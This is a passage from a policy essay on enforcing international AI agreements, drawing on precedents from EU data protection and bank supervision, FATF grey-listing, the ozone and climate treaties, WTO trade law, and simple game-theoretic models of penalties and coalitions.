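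That would take people, and the AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, a Commission official told Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The two teams had fewer than two and a half people for each company that received a request in August, and they also had other work. The Associated Press reported that the office was gaining another 38 people, in a story ABC News published as *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), but Soares describes these posts as a proposal that still depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

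The office also answers to politicians. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and warned of "a very big price". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a September New York Times report that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to step up AI regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, said enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like.

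These pressures differ from those on a company's home regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, so the Commission has little reason to protect them and some reason to fear the US government. A case against Mistral AI, which is French, would better test whether a central European body can act against a favoured European company.

### The European Central Bank takes over

Euro-area governments went further with banks. After the financial crisis, many of them no longer trusted one another's supervisors, who had let domestic banks hide losses. In June 2012 their leaders agreed that once a single supervisor existed, a joint rescue fund could put money directly into struggling banks. Countries gave up control partly to get access to the money or to make sure others would not waste it.

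In November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) began to directly supervise the euro area's 120 largest banking groups, which held more than 80% of its banking assets. National supervisors continued to supervise about 3,500 smaller banks. A team of ECB and national staff supervises each large bank, and the team's leader normally comes from a different country than the bank.

Before the handover, the ECB and national supervisors spent a year examining 130 banks, using a single definition of a bad loan. This added €136 billion to the banks' reported bad loans, an increase of about 18%. The review also found that 25 banks were short of capital. Some of the increase in bad loans came from the stricter definition, so not all of it reflects leniency, but national supervisors had been free to use looser definitions for years.

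The ECB can take over the supervision of any smaller bank from its national supervisor whenever consistent standards require it. In 2019 it took over supervision of PNB Banka in Latvia at the Latvian supervisor's request, and that August it declared the bank to be failing. A small regulator facing a powerful local company may welcome a central body that can take the blame.

The ECB has been cautious too. In 2023 the European Court of Auditors found that the ECB had not raised capital requirements enough for the banks with the most credit risk, and had made too little use of its stronger powers when banks' weaknesses persisted.

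### What a backup power needs

These cases suggest four requirements for a power to overrule national regulators. It must be clear when the power applies, and a deadline must stop the national regulator from waiting indefinitely. The central body needs information that does not come from the regulator it may overrule, and enough staff to take on the case.

| Power | Trigger | Deadline | Independent information | Staff |
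|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR dispute ruling | An objection to a draft | Tight once the board has the case; none for the draft until 2027 | Other authorities' objections, but mostly the lead authority's file | National authorities and a small secretariat |
| GDPR emergency ruling | An authority's claim of urgency | Two weeks | What the complaining authority can find | The same |
| AI Office's powers over models | The office's own judgement | None for opening a case | Model access, whistleblowers, expert alerts | About 70 people in the two main teams |
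| ECB takeover of a smaller bank | The ECB's judgement, or a national request | None | Banks' regular reports and the ECB's own inspections | A large permanent supervisory staff |

The ECB manages without a deadline because it already receives data on the banks and can act on its own initiative. The data protection board has neither advantage, so its deadlines matter much more. Hamburg's request failed because the board had the power to act but too little evidence to justify using it.

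For AI, a serious incident would be a good trigger, because outsiders can often see that one has happened. A home regulator could have 60 days from another government's complaint to open an investigation or explain why not, after which a central body could take the case. If Australia had complained about the Medicare breach on 10 September 2026, the day OpenAI sent its email, the deadline would have passed on 9 November. The central body would then need a right to see OpenAI's records, and it would need engineers who could read them. Otherwise, it too would depend on OpenAI for answers.

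### Courts, votes and a global regime

The obvious objection to copying this system is that it relies on courts whose rulings EU members accept. In December 2022 the data protection board told the DPC to carry out a wider investigation of Meta. The DPC thought the board had exceeded its powers and sued to have the instruction annulled, but lost in January 2025. If a global AI body gave the same instruction to an American regulator, there would be no court to uphold it. Even the World Trade Organization's respected appeals body has not functioned since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of its judges.

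Part of the European system could work without a supranational court. The Irish regulator, not the data protection board, fined Meta, and it did so under law that Irish courts apply. Members of an AI agreement could likewise pass laws requiring their regulators to carry out the central body's decisions within a month, and domestic courts could then enforce those laws. This would work reasonably well in Canada or Japan, but it would offer little protection in China, where the courts answer to the Communist Party, or in the United States if Congress repealed the law.

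Voting is probably a harder obstacle than courts. Ireland accepted a board on which other countries can outvote it because it gets a lot from EU membership as a whole. The United States and China would get much less from an AI agreement and would be reluctant to let a majority of importing states decide cases against their leading labs.

Governments might accept a weaker backup power that let the central body investigate but not punish. The voluntary monitoring of firms in the IAIO proposal could serve this purpose if governments agreed in advance that it would start automatically whenever their regulator missed a deadline. The home regulator would still choose the penalty, but only after the central body had published its findings. The secrecy problem would remain in the few cases where a regulator had failed to act, though the central body could leave technical details out of its published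 findings.

Central enforcers can also be slow or timid, as the AI Office and the ECB have shown to some degree. An agreement should therefore let other countries protect themselves while they wait for the central enforcer to act. Norway's three-month ban is a useful model because it took effect without anyone's permission, applied only in Norway, and forced the board to take a position before the ban expired. A country could temporarily ban an AI product on its own market in the same way, but not a foreign lab's internal tests.

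## Market access as the incentive to enforce

The United States and China are unlikely to let other countries outvote them on a case against one of their own labs. But their companies want foreign customers, and nearly every country that hopes to develop AI has to buy chips from abroad. Trager and colleagues would use this trade to reward governments that enforce the rules, through a market-access condition that allows trade in AI products or inputs only with countries that meet the standard. The IAIO would issue the certificates, and each member's customs and export-licensing offices would enforce the condition under national law.

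### Three trade rules

The first rule covers imports. A member would allow the sale of an AI product only if every country in its supply chain held a certificate. Suppose a Brazilian company built a medical assistant on a model from an uncertified country. Canada would have to refuse the assistant even if Brazil held a certificate. The company would have a reason to switch to a model from a certified country, and the first model's developer would have a reason to ask its government for a competent regulator.

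Under the second rule, members would not export chips, models or other AI inputs to uncertified countries. Groups of countries already coordinate export controls on missile technology, nuclear equipment and chemicals that have both peaceful and military uses. Trager and colleagues note that these groups have a "no undercut" policy, so a buyer that one member has refused can't buy from another.

The third rule would make the other two compulsory. After some lead time, a country could hold a certificate only if its own law contained both trade restrictions.

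Suppose a government stops enforcing the rules and the IAIO withdraws the country's certificate, but members are free to decide how to respond. If Japan cuts off trade, Japanese companies lose sales and the other country may retaliate, while every member benefits from the pressure. Japan would do better to keep trading and let others act. The other members can reason the same way, so the country that stopped enforcing may lose very little.

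The third rule would make enforcement the default, because Japanese law would already contain the ban, which would take effect when the certificate lapsed. A Japanese government that wanted to spare the offender would have to change the law and risk Japan's own certificate. Several other members would have to do the same before the offender got much relief. Trager and colleagues say that a similar requirement has worked well in parts of shipping regulation.

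The IAIO would still have to withdraw the certificate, and members that didn't want to lose the trade would argue against doing so. The United States and China might have reserved seats on the board. It would help if certificates expired on a fixed date unless the board renewed them, because an offender's allies would then have to win a vote, not just block one.

### When a large market leaves

Trager and colleagues warn that if a key state left the agreement, a series of others could follow. The agreement would then shrink to a version with voluntary trade restrictions, if it survived at all.

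For example, suppose five countries, A to E, make up 40%, 20%, 15%, 15% and 10% of the world market for AI. Members trade only with members, and outsiders only with outsiders. Enforcing the rules costs each member as much as losing access to 10% of the market. Then A leaves, and the others decide one at a time whether to stay.

| Country | Foreign market if it stays, minus the cost of enforcing | Foreign market if it leaves |
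|---|---|---|
| B | 40 − 10 = 30 | 40 |
| C, after B leaves | 25 − 10 = 15 | 60 |
| D, after C leaves | 10 − 10 = 0 | 75 |
| E, after D leaves | 0 − 10 = −10 | 90 |

Everyone leaves the agreement. If E had left first, B would have compared 60 points for staying with 10 for leaving, and the agreement would have held.

A can even gain by leaving the agreement if the others follow. While the agreement holds, A gets 50 points, which is 60 for access to the other four markets minus 10 for enforcing. If A leaves alone, it gets nothing, but if everyone follows, it gets 60 without having to enforce. A government that expected the others to follow would therefore have a reason to leave.

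If the trade restrictions were voluntary, B could keep its certificate and go on trading with A. This would prevent a cascade, but A would also lose little by leaving. Compulsory restrictions work well against a small country that breaks the rules, but can set off a cascade when a large one does. They also make the system hard to start, since the first member would cut itself off from trade with everyone else. Governments could avoid this by agreeing that the trade rules take effect only once members make up most of the market.

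### What treaties have achieved

Trager and colleagues support their trade rules by citing a 2022 review of research on whether treaties work. Poirier and Hoffman, who co-wrote the review, summarise it in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. It covered 224 quantitative studies of treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. Only the trade and finance treaties made measurable progress towards their goals.

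In the other five fields, treaties did no better if they had mechanisms for complaints, oversight or transparency. Enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only design choice that showed promise. This raises doubts about the AI texts of autumn 2026, which rely almost entirely on oversight and transparency.

The review supports the IAIO's trade rules less directly than Trager and colleagues suggest. They cite it as evidence that treaties with a trade component are more likely to work, but the successful treaties were themselves about trade or finance. A country joins a tariff agreement to get new customers, whereas an AI safety agreement requires it to slow down some of its own companies. The review did not test whether adding trade penalties to that kind of treaty makes governments comply.

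The finding on enforcement is more relevant, but it is a correlation. Governments choose which treaties contain sanctions, and they may accept sanctions mostly where they already expect to comply.

Poirier and Hoffman also report that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with increases in child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may have signed for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they would face few consequences for not complying. An AI certificate that governments could earn mainly by signing agreements and passing laws would tempt them in the same way.

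### The grey list and new laws

The FATF's grey list is a closer test of market pressure. It names countries that have promised to fix weak controls on money laundering and terrorist financing. The FATF does not tell anyone to stop trading with these countries, but banks may see them as risky and delay payments, charge more or close accounts. Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) argues that this pressure led many more governments to make terrorist financing a crime.

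Countries changed their laws quickly. According to a talk by Morse at the UCLA Burkle Center, about 20 countries had strong laws on terrorist financing in 2009, and more than 100 had them six years later. The FATF began its current system of lists in February 2010. Almost every listed country adopted a strong law within 60 months, compared with about 25% of the others, even though the listed countries had started with the weakest systems.

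Countries that depended heavily on cross-border banking complied fastest, which is consistent with market pressure being the cause. But governments also knew they had to fix their laws to get off the list, and some faced direct political pressure, such as Turkey, which the FATF threatened to suspend. The figures are therefore good evidence that listing changes laws, but weaker evidence that pressure from bankers was the reason.

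Powerful countries felt less of this pressure. Morse noted that Germany and Brazil, which were not on the list, adopted comprehensive laws much more slowly than some listed countries. The United States has never been on the list, even though it got the lowest grade for company ownership in 2016.

### Does listing cost money?

Researchers disagree about how much grey-listing costs a country. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) reports that Morse's 2019 study of 39 countries, ten of them grey-listed, found that bank inflows fell by about 15–16%. The paper's own analysis, done for the International Monetary Fund, covered 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and used software to choose which other influences to control for. It found that total capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

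*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) covers 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list, and finds a drop of 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, that is a loss of roughly $325 million to $650 million a quarter, compared with $1.9 billion under Kida and Paetzold's estimate.

Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, doubt that markets enforce the FATF's standards. Banks can consult many other official lists and buy detailed risk profiles of individual clients, so they may learn little from a warning about a whole country. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) found mostly negative correlations, especially between 2008 and 2015, but also some positive ones, and cautioned against treating either as proof of an effect.

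The effect of the list is hard to isolate because countries are listed for weak controls, which might put investors off anyway. Lagarda and Verastegui's best answer is to compare flows just before and just after the FATF publishes its decision. A country's weaknesses change little in such a short time, but inflows still dropped by 1.2–1.4 percentage points. Another event in the same quarter could distort the result, and the method misses whatever banks did in anticipation. After a country left the list, inflows recovered only 40–70% of the drop. The researchers think this is because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have cut.

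*No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) examines stronger anti-money-laundering policies rather than the list. Using the staggered timing of FATF reviews, it finds that trade between pairs of countries fell by 4% on average while foreign direct investment rose by 8%. Good regulation may therefore attract investment by itself, though it comes with less trade.

Governments seem to have believed that being listed by the FATF was expensive, whether or not it was, and that belief may have been enough to make them pass laws. The FATF's much lower grades for results than for laws show that it did not make them enforce those laws. If AI certificates depended only on whether a country had passed laws, the IAIO could similarly expect many countries to pass laws that their regulators barely use.

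### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known environmental treaty with trade restrictions. It required members to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the CFCs used in fridges and aerosol cans. From 1990 members could not import these chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could not export the chemicals to those countries. The treaty also provided for a ban on certain products containing the chemicals, such as fridges. Every UN member state eventually joined, and the world has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30*.

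Nobody can say how much of this the trade limits achieved. Chemical companies also developed substitutes, scientists found a hole in the ozone layer, and from 1991 a fund paid poorer countries to change their factories. There was only one treaty and every country joined it, so researchers have nothing to compare it with.

Taiwan is a partial test of this incentive. It could not join the treaty because it is not a UN member, and it got no money from the fund, but it still followed the phase-out. One obvious reason is that members could keep trading with an outsider that proved it met the treaty's requirements. An AI agreement would need a similar exception, since Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and could not join the IAIO if the IAIO were a UN agency.

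The treaty's members also considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but didn't contain them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible. The IAIO's import rule covers the whole supply chain, so it would face the same problem.

### Tracing AI across borders

Trade rules need a place where officials can stop the goods. For AI, this depends on what is crossing the border.

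| What crosses the border | Where a government could stop it | How a buyer could get round the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Chip makers, exporters and customs | Smuggling, or renting chips in another country |
| Online services | The developer, app stores and payment companies | Hiding the user's location, or buying through a reseller |
| Downloadable models | Hosting sites and large business users | Copying the file from anywhere |
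| Goods and software made with AI | The importer's paperwork | Saying nothing about the AI |

Chips are the easiest to control because Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features. Smugglers still get some through. In December 2025, American prosecutors said they had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, some of them to China.

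Models are much harder to stop. In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had published its latest model for anyone to download, and within days Microsoft and Amazon were offering it to their cloud customers. If China had no IAIO certificate, members would have to prevent these American companies from selling the model, and would have to recognise the model even after another developer had modified and renamed it.

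If a product was only designed or programmed with AI, customs officers would have almost no way to tell whether the model came from a certified country. A car looks the same either way. Trager and colleagues mention that timber certifiers trace wood from the forest to the shop, and that technical marks can establish the origin of digital files. But an engineer who retypes a model's advice leaves no such mark. A narrower rule, covering only services and products that run a model, would miss some uses but would give officials something they could test.

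A trade rule could also require importers to declare which models their products run, with penalties for lying. This would probably work reasonably well for a bank or a carmaker, since large companies have auditors and a reputation to protect. It would do little about a criminal group running a downloaded model, but trade rules are not suited to that problem.

### Who could shut out the United States or China?

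An aviation downgrade worked on Mexico because Mexican airlines needed American passengers. In AI, most importing countries need American models more than American developers need any one country's market. A government that banned American models would put its own companies at a disadvantage, and if it banned Chinese models as well, it would have few frontier models left.

The EU has the best chance of any importer, since hardly any developer would want to give up a market of about 450 million people. Even so, a general ban on American AI would hurt European companies, and the US government would probably retaliate.

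The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could in theory stop supplying the United States with chipmaking machines, chips and memory, but Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence. Washington also has some control over the sale of ASML's machines because they contain American parts. China can answer a trade ban with one of its own, as it did in 2025 when it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics manufacturers need.

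The United States and China also have little trade in AI services to withhold from each other. OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell to users in China, so they would lose no sales there if the United States lost its certificate.

The most promising pressure comes from countries where American and Chinese companies compete for customers. If India, Indonesia, Brazil and the Gulf states bought only from certified countries, and either the United States or China lost its certificate, the other could take over its sales. Buyers would still have a good alternative, so they would lose far less than if they had to exclude both. But this works only if at least one of the two has a certificate, and it is possible that neither will want one.

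Market access is more likely to influence countries that have or plan large data centres and depend on imported chips. Influencing them would make it harder for developers to escape the rules by training abroad, but it would leave the problem of the two leading powers mostly unsolved.

### Chip controls for other purposes

The United States already restricts chip exports, but mainly for security reasons. In October 2022 it limited sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, citing military uses. In January 2025 the Biden administration published rules that sorted the world's countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy almost freely, most others faced limits, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, could buy almost nothing. Data centre operators could get more chips by meeting security requirements, but no country could move to a less restricted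 group by setting up a good AI regulator.

The Trump administration withdrew that system in May 2025. In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25% of the proceeds. The H200 is more powerful than the chips Nvidia had previously been allowed to offer China. Alliances, military rivalry and money explain these decisions much better than anyone's record on AI safety.

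Trager and colleagues acknowledge that a certificate would probably be necessary for chip exports but not sufficient. This weakens the incentive to seek one. Suppose certification costs a country $1 billion and access to chips is worth $3 billion. If a certificate guaranteed access that the country could not get otherwise, the net gain would be $2 billion. But if a certificate only raised the country's chance of getting the chips from 60% to 80%, the expected benefit would be $0.6 billion, which is less than the cost of certification.

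Exporting governments could strengthen the incentive by promising to approve sales to certified countries within a fixed time unless they gave a specific security reason not to. The United States might refuse, because it would lose a bargaining tool it uses for many other purposes.

Import bans are also open to misuse, as the EU's treatment of Swiss stock exchanges showed. Leaving the decision to the IAIO would make misuse harder, but members could still press its board to treat allies leniently and competitors harshly.

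### Would trade law allow it?

Trager and colleagues think the trade restrictions they propose would probably comply with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, if those rules apply to AI, which is debatable. The rules allow exceptions for measures necessary to protect life or health, provided a government does not discriminate arbitrarily or disguise protectionism as safety. To decide whether a measure is necessary, WTO panels consider how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim, how severely it restricts trade, and whether a milder alternative is reasonably available.

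The proposal's supporters could easily argue that preventing AI disasters is important, but they would have more trouble showing that a ban on every AI product from a country was necessary, since testing each model might be enough. International standards would help, because WTO rules on technical requirements favour them over one country's own standards.

A WTO case about shrimp is a close parallel. Under a 1989 law, the United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the WTO's appeals body accepted the law's aim but ruled that the United States had applied it unfairly, giving some countries three years to adapt and others only four months, and turning away shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if they came from an uncertified country. In 2001 the appeals body accepted a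 revised version, which recognised different but equally effective national programmes and allowed in safely caught shipments from uncertified countries.

The IAIO would therefore be in a stronger legal position if a careful developer in an uncertified country could prove that its own model met the standard. But this exception would weaken the incentive that certification is meant to create. If a country's best companies could export without a certificate, they would have less reason to press their government for a regulator.

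Governments could instead rely on the national-security exception, which lets a country take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The United States maintains that each country can judge for itself whether the exception applies, but WTO panels disagree. In 2019 one ruled that it could check whether the circumstances the exception requires, such as war or another emergency in international relations, existed. In 2022 others rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium. A ban on models that help people make weapons might pass this test, but a ban on unreliable medical chatbots would fit the health exception much better.

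A country that lost such a case could appeal to the WTO's appeals body, which has no judges, and leave the ruling unresolved, as the United States did with the steel decisions. The threat of retaliation by the United States or China would probably deter most governments more than a WTO case would.

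## Penalties strong enough to work and mild enough to attract members

Harsher penalties give members of an AI agreement more reason to enforce its rules, but they also discourage governments from joining. Even an honest government has reason to fear penalties, because auditors make mistakes and a rival with a vote could exploit an error.

### A model of joining and enforcing

Suppose a government can join the agreement and enforce it, join and be lax, or stay out. Its choice depends on these quantities:

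- V is the value of membership, such as access to chips and safer foreign AI.
- O is the value of staying out.
- C is the cost of enforcing, including the profits its companies lose, minus any safety its own citizens gain.
- h is the cost of hiding non-enforcement, for example by running a regulator that only looks busy.
- F is the penalty for non-enforcement.
- p is the chance that the central body penalises a lax member, and q is the chance that it penalises an honest one by mistake.

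| Choice | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Join and enforce | V − C − qF |
| Join and be lax | V − h − pF |
| Stay out | O |

A member enforces if this gets it at least as much as being lax:

V − C − qF ≥ V − h − pF

V cancels out, and collecting the penalties on one side gives (p − q)F ≥ C − h. As long as p is greater than q, this means

F ≥ (C − h)/(p − q)

An honest government joins if V − C − qF ≥ O, which means

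F ≤ (V − C − O)/q

The first formula sets a floor for the penalty and the second sets a ceiling. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, an unsigned 2026 draft, contains a similar model in which AI developers make the choice and staying out has a payoff of zero. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the draft under its ban on AI-written text, but its algebra is easy to check.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose C is 10 points, h is 2, and membership is worth 12 points more than staying out. If auditors catch half of lax members and wrongly penalise 5% of honest ones, the floor is 8/0.45, or about 17.8, and the ceiling is 2/0.05, or 40. A penalty of 25 would work, because an honest member would expect to end up 0.75 points better off than an outsider, and a lax one 2.5 points worse off.

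Now suppose the auditors are less accurate, so that p is 0.2 and q is 0.1. The penalty must be at least 80 to make members enforce and at most 20 to attract honest governments, so no penalty works. Governments would join and be lax if the penalty were below 50, and would stay out if it were higher.

If trade restrictions on outsiders lower O by 8 points, the ceiling rises to 100, and any penalty from 80 to 100 works. But one honest member in ten would wrongly lose at least 80 points, which governments might not tolerate for long. Better audits could allow milder penalties. If they cut q from 0.1 to 0.03, penalties between about 47 and 67 would work without any trade restrictions.

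Some penalty works only if

p/q ≥ (V − O − h)/(V − O − C)

With the original values, the right-hand side is 5, so auditors must be at least five times as likely to penalise a lax member as an honest one. A larger penalty cannot make up for a lower ratio. Accurate audits can therefore matter more than harsh penalties, and secrecy could cause AI auditors both to miss lax members and to penalise honest ones.

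The model describes one government making one choice with fixed values. In reality, what a government loses by enforcing depends on whether its rivals enforce, and membership becomes more valuable as others join. Governments can also enforce half-heartedly or misjudge p and q. The model also assumes that other members will impose the penalty even if doing so hurts them.

It also assumes that a government cannot avoid the penalty. If the points are annual, an honest member in the first example gains only 2 points a year from the agreement, before any mistaken penalties. Faced with a 25-point penalty, it might leave, unless trade restrictions would make it lose by leaving too.

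### Why binding agreements are harder to negotiate

When governments negotiate, they know whether an agreement is likely to hold. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, divides cooperation into two stages. States first bargain over which deal to adopt, and then keep deciding whether to honour it. If they care a lot about the future, the deal is easier to enforce, because a state that cheats has more to lose. But they also bargain harder, because whoever gets the better terms will benefit for longer.

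Fearon models the bargaining as a war of attrition, in which two states prefer different deals and go without either until one gives in. Suppose each state gains 20% more from its preferred deal than from the other, compared with having no deal, and discounts the future by 10% a year. In the slowest equilibrium, the chance that they agree within a year is about 63%. If they discount the future by only 5% a year, the chance falls to about 39%, and the average wait doubles to two years.

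Trade negotiations have often looked like this. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, negotiators made the key concessions only in May 1967, just before the American president's authority to conclude a deal expired. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and Europe let such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to concede on farm subsidies.

States have little reason to bargain seriously over a deal they expect to be unenforceable. Fearon notes that they may instead sign vague agreements for other political purposes. This could be one reason governments produced several AI texts so quickly in autumn 2026, since none of them would impose penalties.

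Fearon's main model allows only two possible deals, and bargaining theory makes no clear prediction about delay when states can choose from many compromises. Still, states in the model settle faster when a deal will last a shorter time, so they might speed up talks on AI by agreeing on a computation threshold for two years and then renegotiating it. But a member that expects the agreement to end soon has less reason to keep enforcing it.

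### Small or shallow coalitions

No world government can force states to keep a treaty, so each member must find it worthwhile to stay. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) finds in two different models that such agreements can achieve little when many countries share a resource.

The economist William Nordhaus explains why in *Climate Clubs* (2015). In a simple example with the same structure as his, ten identical countries can each cut pollution. Each unit that any country cuts gives all ten countries 1 point each, and a country that cuts n units loses n²/2 points. A country acting alone cuts one unit, because a second would lose it 1.5 points and gain it only 1. Members of a coalition also count one another's gains, so in a coalition of four, each cuts four units. If a member leaves, the others reduce their cuts to suit the smaller coalition.

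| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

If every country acts alone, each gets 9.5 points. They would all be far better off in a coalition of ten, but each would do better still by leaving while the other nine kept cutting. Only coalitions of two or three are stable.

A large coalition can survive if it requires very little of its members. Downs and colleagues warned about this kind of shallow cooperation. An AI agreement with fifty members would be easy to sustain if it imposed no burdensome duties.

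These results are less discouraging for frontier AI than for the climate. Companies in the United States and China build most frontier models, so a coalition of just those two countries would cover most frontier development. However, the example leaves out rivalry. Each country might care more about beating the other than about the points they could both gain.

### Climate clubs

Nordhaus's solution is a club whose members charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and put the same tariff on all imports from outsiders. He tested 44 versions of the club in a model of 15 regions, pairing each of four carbon prices with each of eleven tariffs from 0% to 10%.

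With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $12.50 or $25 per ton, a tariff of 2% or more was enough for full participation. At $50, a 5% tariff secured over 90% of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10% tariff could not get every region to join. With medium tariffs, the global average carbon price was lower than with a $50 target, because most regions preferred paying the tariff to making such expensive cuts. Staying out also became cheaper because few members were left to charge the tariff.

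An ambitious AI standard could fail in the same way. If raising the standard makes enforcement more expensive while the penalty for staying out remains the same, the governments that matter most may leave, and the world may end up less safe than under a modest standard.

Nordhaus also calculated whether the United States would benefit from joining if the carbon price were $25 and the other high-income countries had joined. Without tariffs, joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out. With a 4% tariff, staying out would cost it $15.6 billion in trade, while joining would gain it $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on the remaining outsiders. Overall, it would be $44.1 billion better off as a member. In the earlier model, the tariff lowers O and raises V. The increase in V shrinks as more countries join, because fewer outsiders are left to charge.

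The simulations assume that outsiders do not retaliate, and Nordhaus would change trade law to forbid retaliation. That is a strong assumption about the United States or China. The simulations also assume that every government that joins keeps its promises. They therefore help estimate how large a penalty for non-enforcement can be before it deters governments from joining, but not how large it must be to make members enforce the rules.

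Another of his findings counts against plans to restrict only AI trade. He compared his uniform tariff with the more popular idea of taxing imports according to the carbon emitted in making them. The carbon-based taxes did little to increase participation, partly because most emissions come from things that countries don't export. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of its electricity. Similarly, restrictions on AI products would not affect a model that a lab uses internally. A tariff on all of a country's goods would put more pressure on its government, but it could also start a much bigger trade war.

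### Kyoto and Paris

The two main climate agreements made opposite choices about how much to demand.

| | Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Paris Agreement (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the targets | Negotiators, for industrialised countries only | Each government, for itself |
| If a country misses its target | It must make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period | It faces no penalty |
| If a country leaves | Nothing | Nothing |
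| United States | Signed but never ratified | Joined, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021, left again in 2026 |

The Kyoto Protocol had a penalty for members that broke their promises, but "there were no penalties for dropping out," as Nordhaus said in a lecture reported in IIASA's *A new model for climate treaties* (2014). Canada, whose emissions were far above its limit, announced in 2011 that it would withdraw, and its environment minister said this would save the country billions of dollars. Japan and Russia stayed in the treaty but refused targets for the second period. When Nordhaus started his simulations with Kyoto's original members and no tariffs, the coalition collapsed every time.

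The countries that stayed bound by their Kyoto targets mostly met them, but many of those targets were easy. Russian and Ukrainian industry had shrunk so much after communism that both countries' emissions were already well below their limits. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that Kyoto's limits are too generous, but that tightening them would not be enough because a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance.

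The Paris Agreement attracted nearly every country by letting governments choose their own commitments. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would still lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, although the agreement aims for well below 2°C. Projected warming has fallen since 2015, but partly because solar power and batteries became cheaper. Nordhaus's *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (Foreign Affairs, 2020) criticises both agreements for relying on voluntary arrangements, which let countries benefit from others' efforts without making their own.

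An AI agreement based on Paris would probably attract more governments than one based on Kyoto, and its regular reports would at least show what each government had promised. But it would not make a government delay a profitable AI model that it wanted to release. An agreement should also avoid Kyoto's opposite mistake, a penalty that a government can escape by leaving.

### Making the penalty workable

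Several design choices can widen the range of penalties that work. The table shows these changes one at a time, starting from the less accurate audits (p = 0.2 and q = 0.1).

| Change | Floor: members enforce | Ceiling: honest governments join | Does any penalty work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | No |
| A warning comes first (p falls to 0.15, q to 0.025) | 64 | 80 | Yes |
| Help with capacity (C falls to 6) | 40 | 60 | Yes |
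| Hiding becomes harder (h rises to 6) | 40 | 20 | No |
| Shared benefits (V rises by 8) | 80 | 100 | Yes |

**Warnings before penalties.** A warning gives an honest government time to correct an auditor's mistake, but a lax one can use that time to tidy its files. The table assumes that three-quarters of wrongly accused members clear themselves and only a quarter of lax members escape the penalty. If half of each group escaped, the floor would rise to 160 and the ceiling only to 40. The central body should therefore withdraw a warning only for evidence of enforcement, such as a reopened case or a model that passes a repeated test, and not for a new law or a training plan.

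The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to phase out the main ozone-depleting chemicals. AI changes too fast for a grace period that long, but a country building a regulator from nothing could reasonably get a year or two. The grace period should delay penalties but not incident reports, which need few staff. The United States and China already have the staff, so they have a weak claim to extra time.

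Helping countries build the capacity to enforce the rules is unusually useful because it makes enforcement less expensive. This lowers the smallest penalty that would work and raises the largest penalty countries would accept and still join. Such help makes little difference where the main drawback of enforcing is a delay to a national champion's best model.

**Escape clauses.** A government under a major cyberattack might want to use a defensive model before the required tests were finished. If the agreement did not allow this, the government might break the rule or leave. But both leading powers see AI as a security matter, so a general exception for national security would let them ignore almost any duty. The Montreal Protocol is a better precedent. It allowed exemptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers, but its members had to approve them collectively and reviewed them regularly.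 An AI emergency could not wait for a vote, so the exemption could begin as soon as the government notified the central body and end after 30 days unless other members renewed it.

**Minimum membership.** The first members of an agreement take on the burden of enforcing it before they get most of the benefits. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma* calculates how much of the world's frontier AI capacity an agreement must cover before honest participants gain from joining. The same calculation applies to governments. Suppose the advantage of membership grows in proportion to coverage and reaches 12 points when the agreement covers 60% of capacity. With the accurate audits and a penalty of 20, an honest member expects to lose 11 points, so the agreement should not take effect until it covers at least 55% of capacity.

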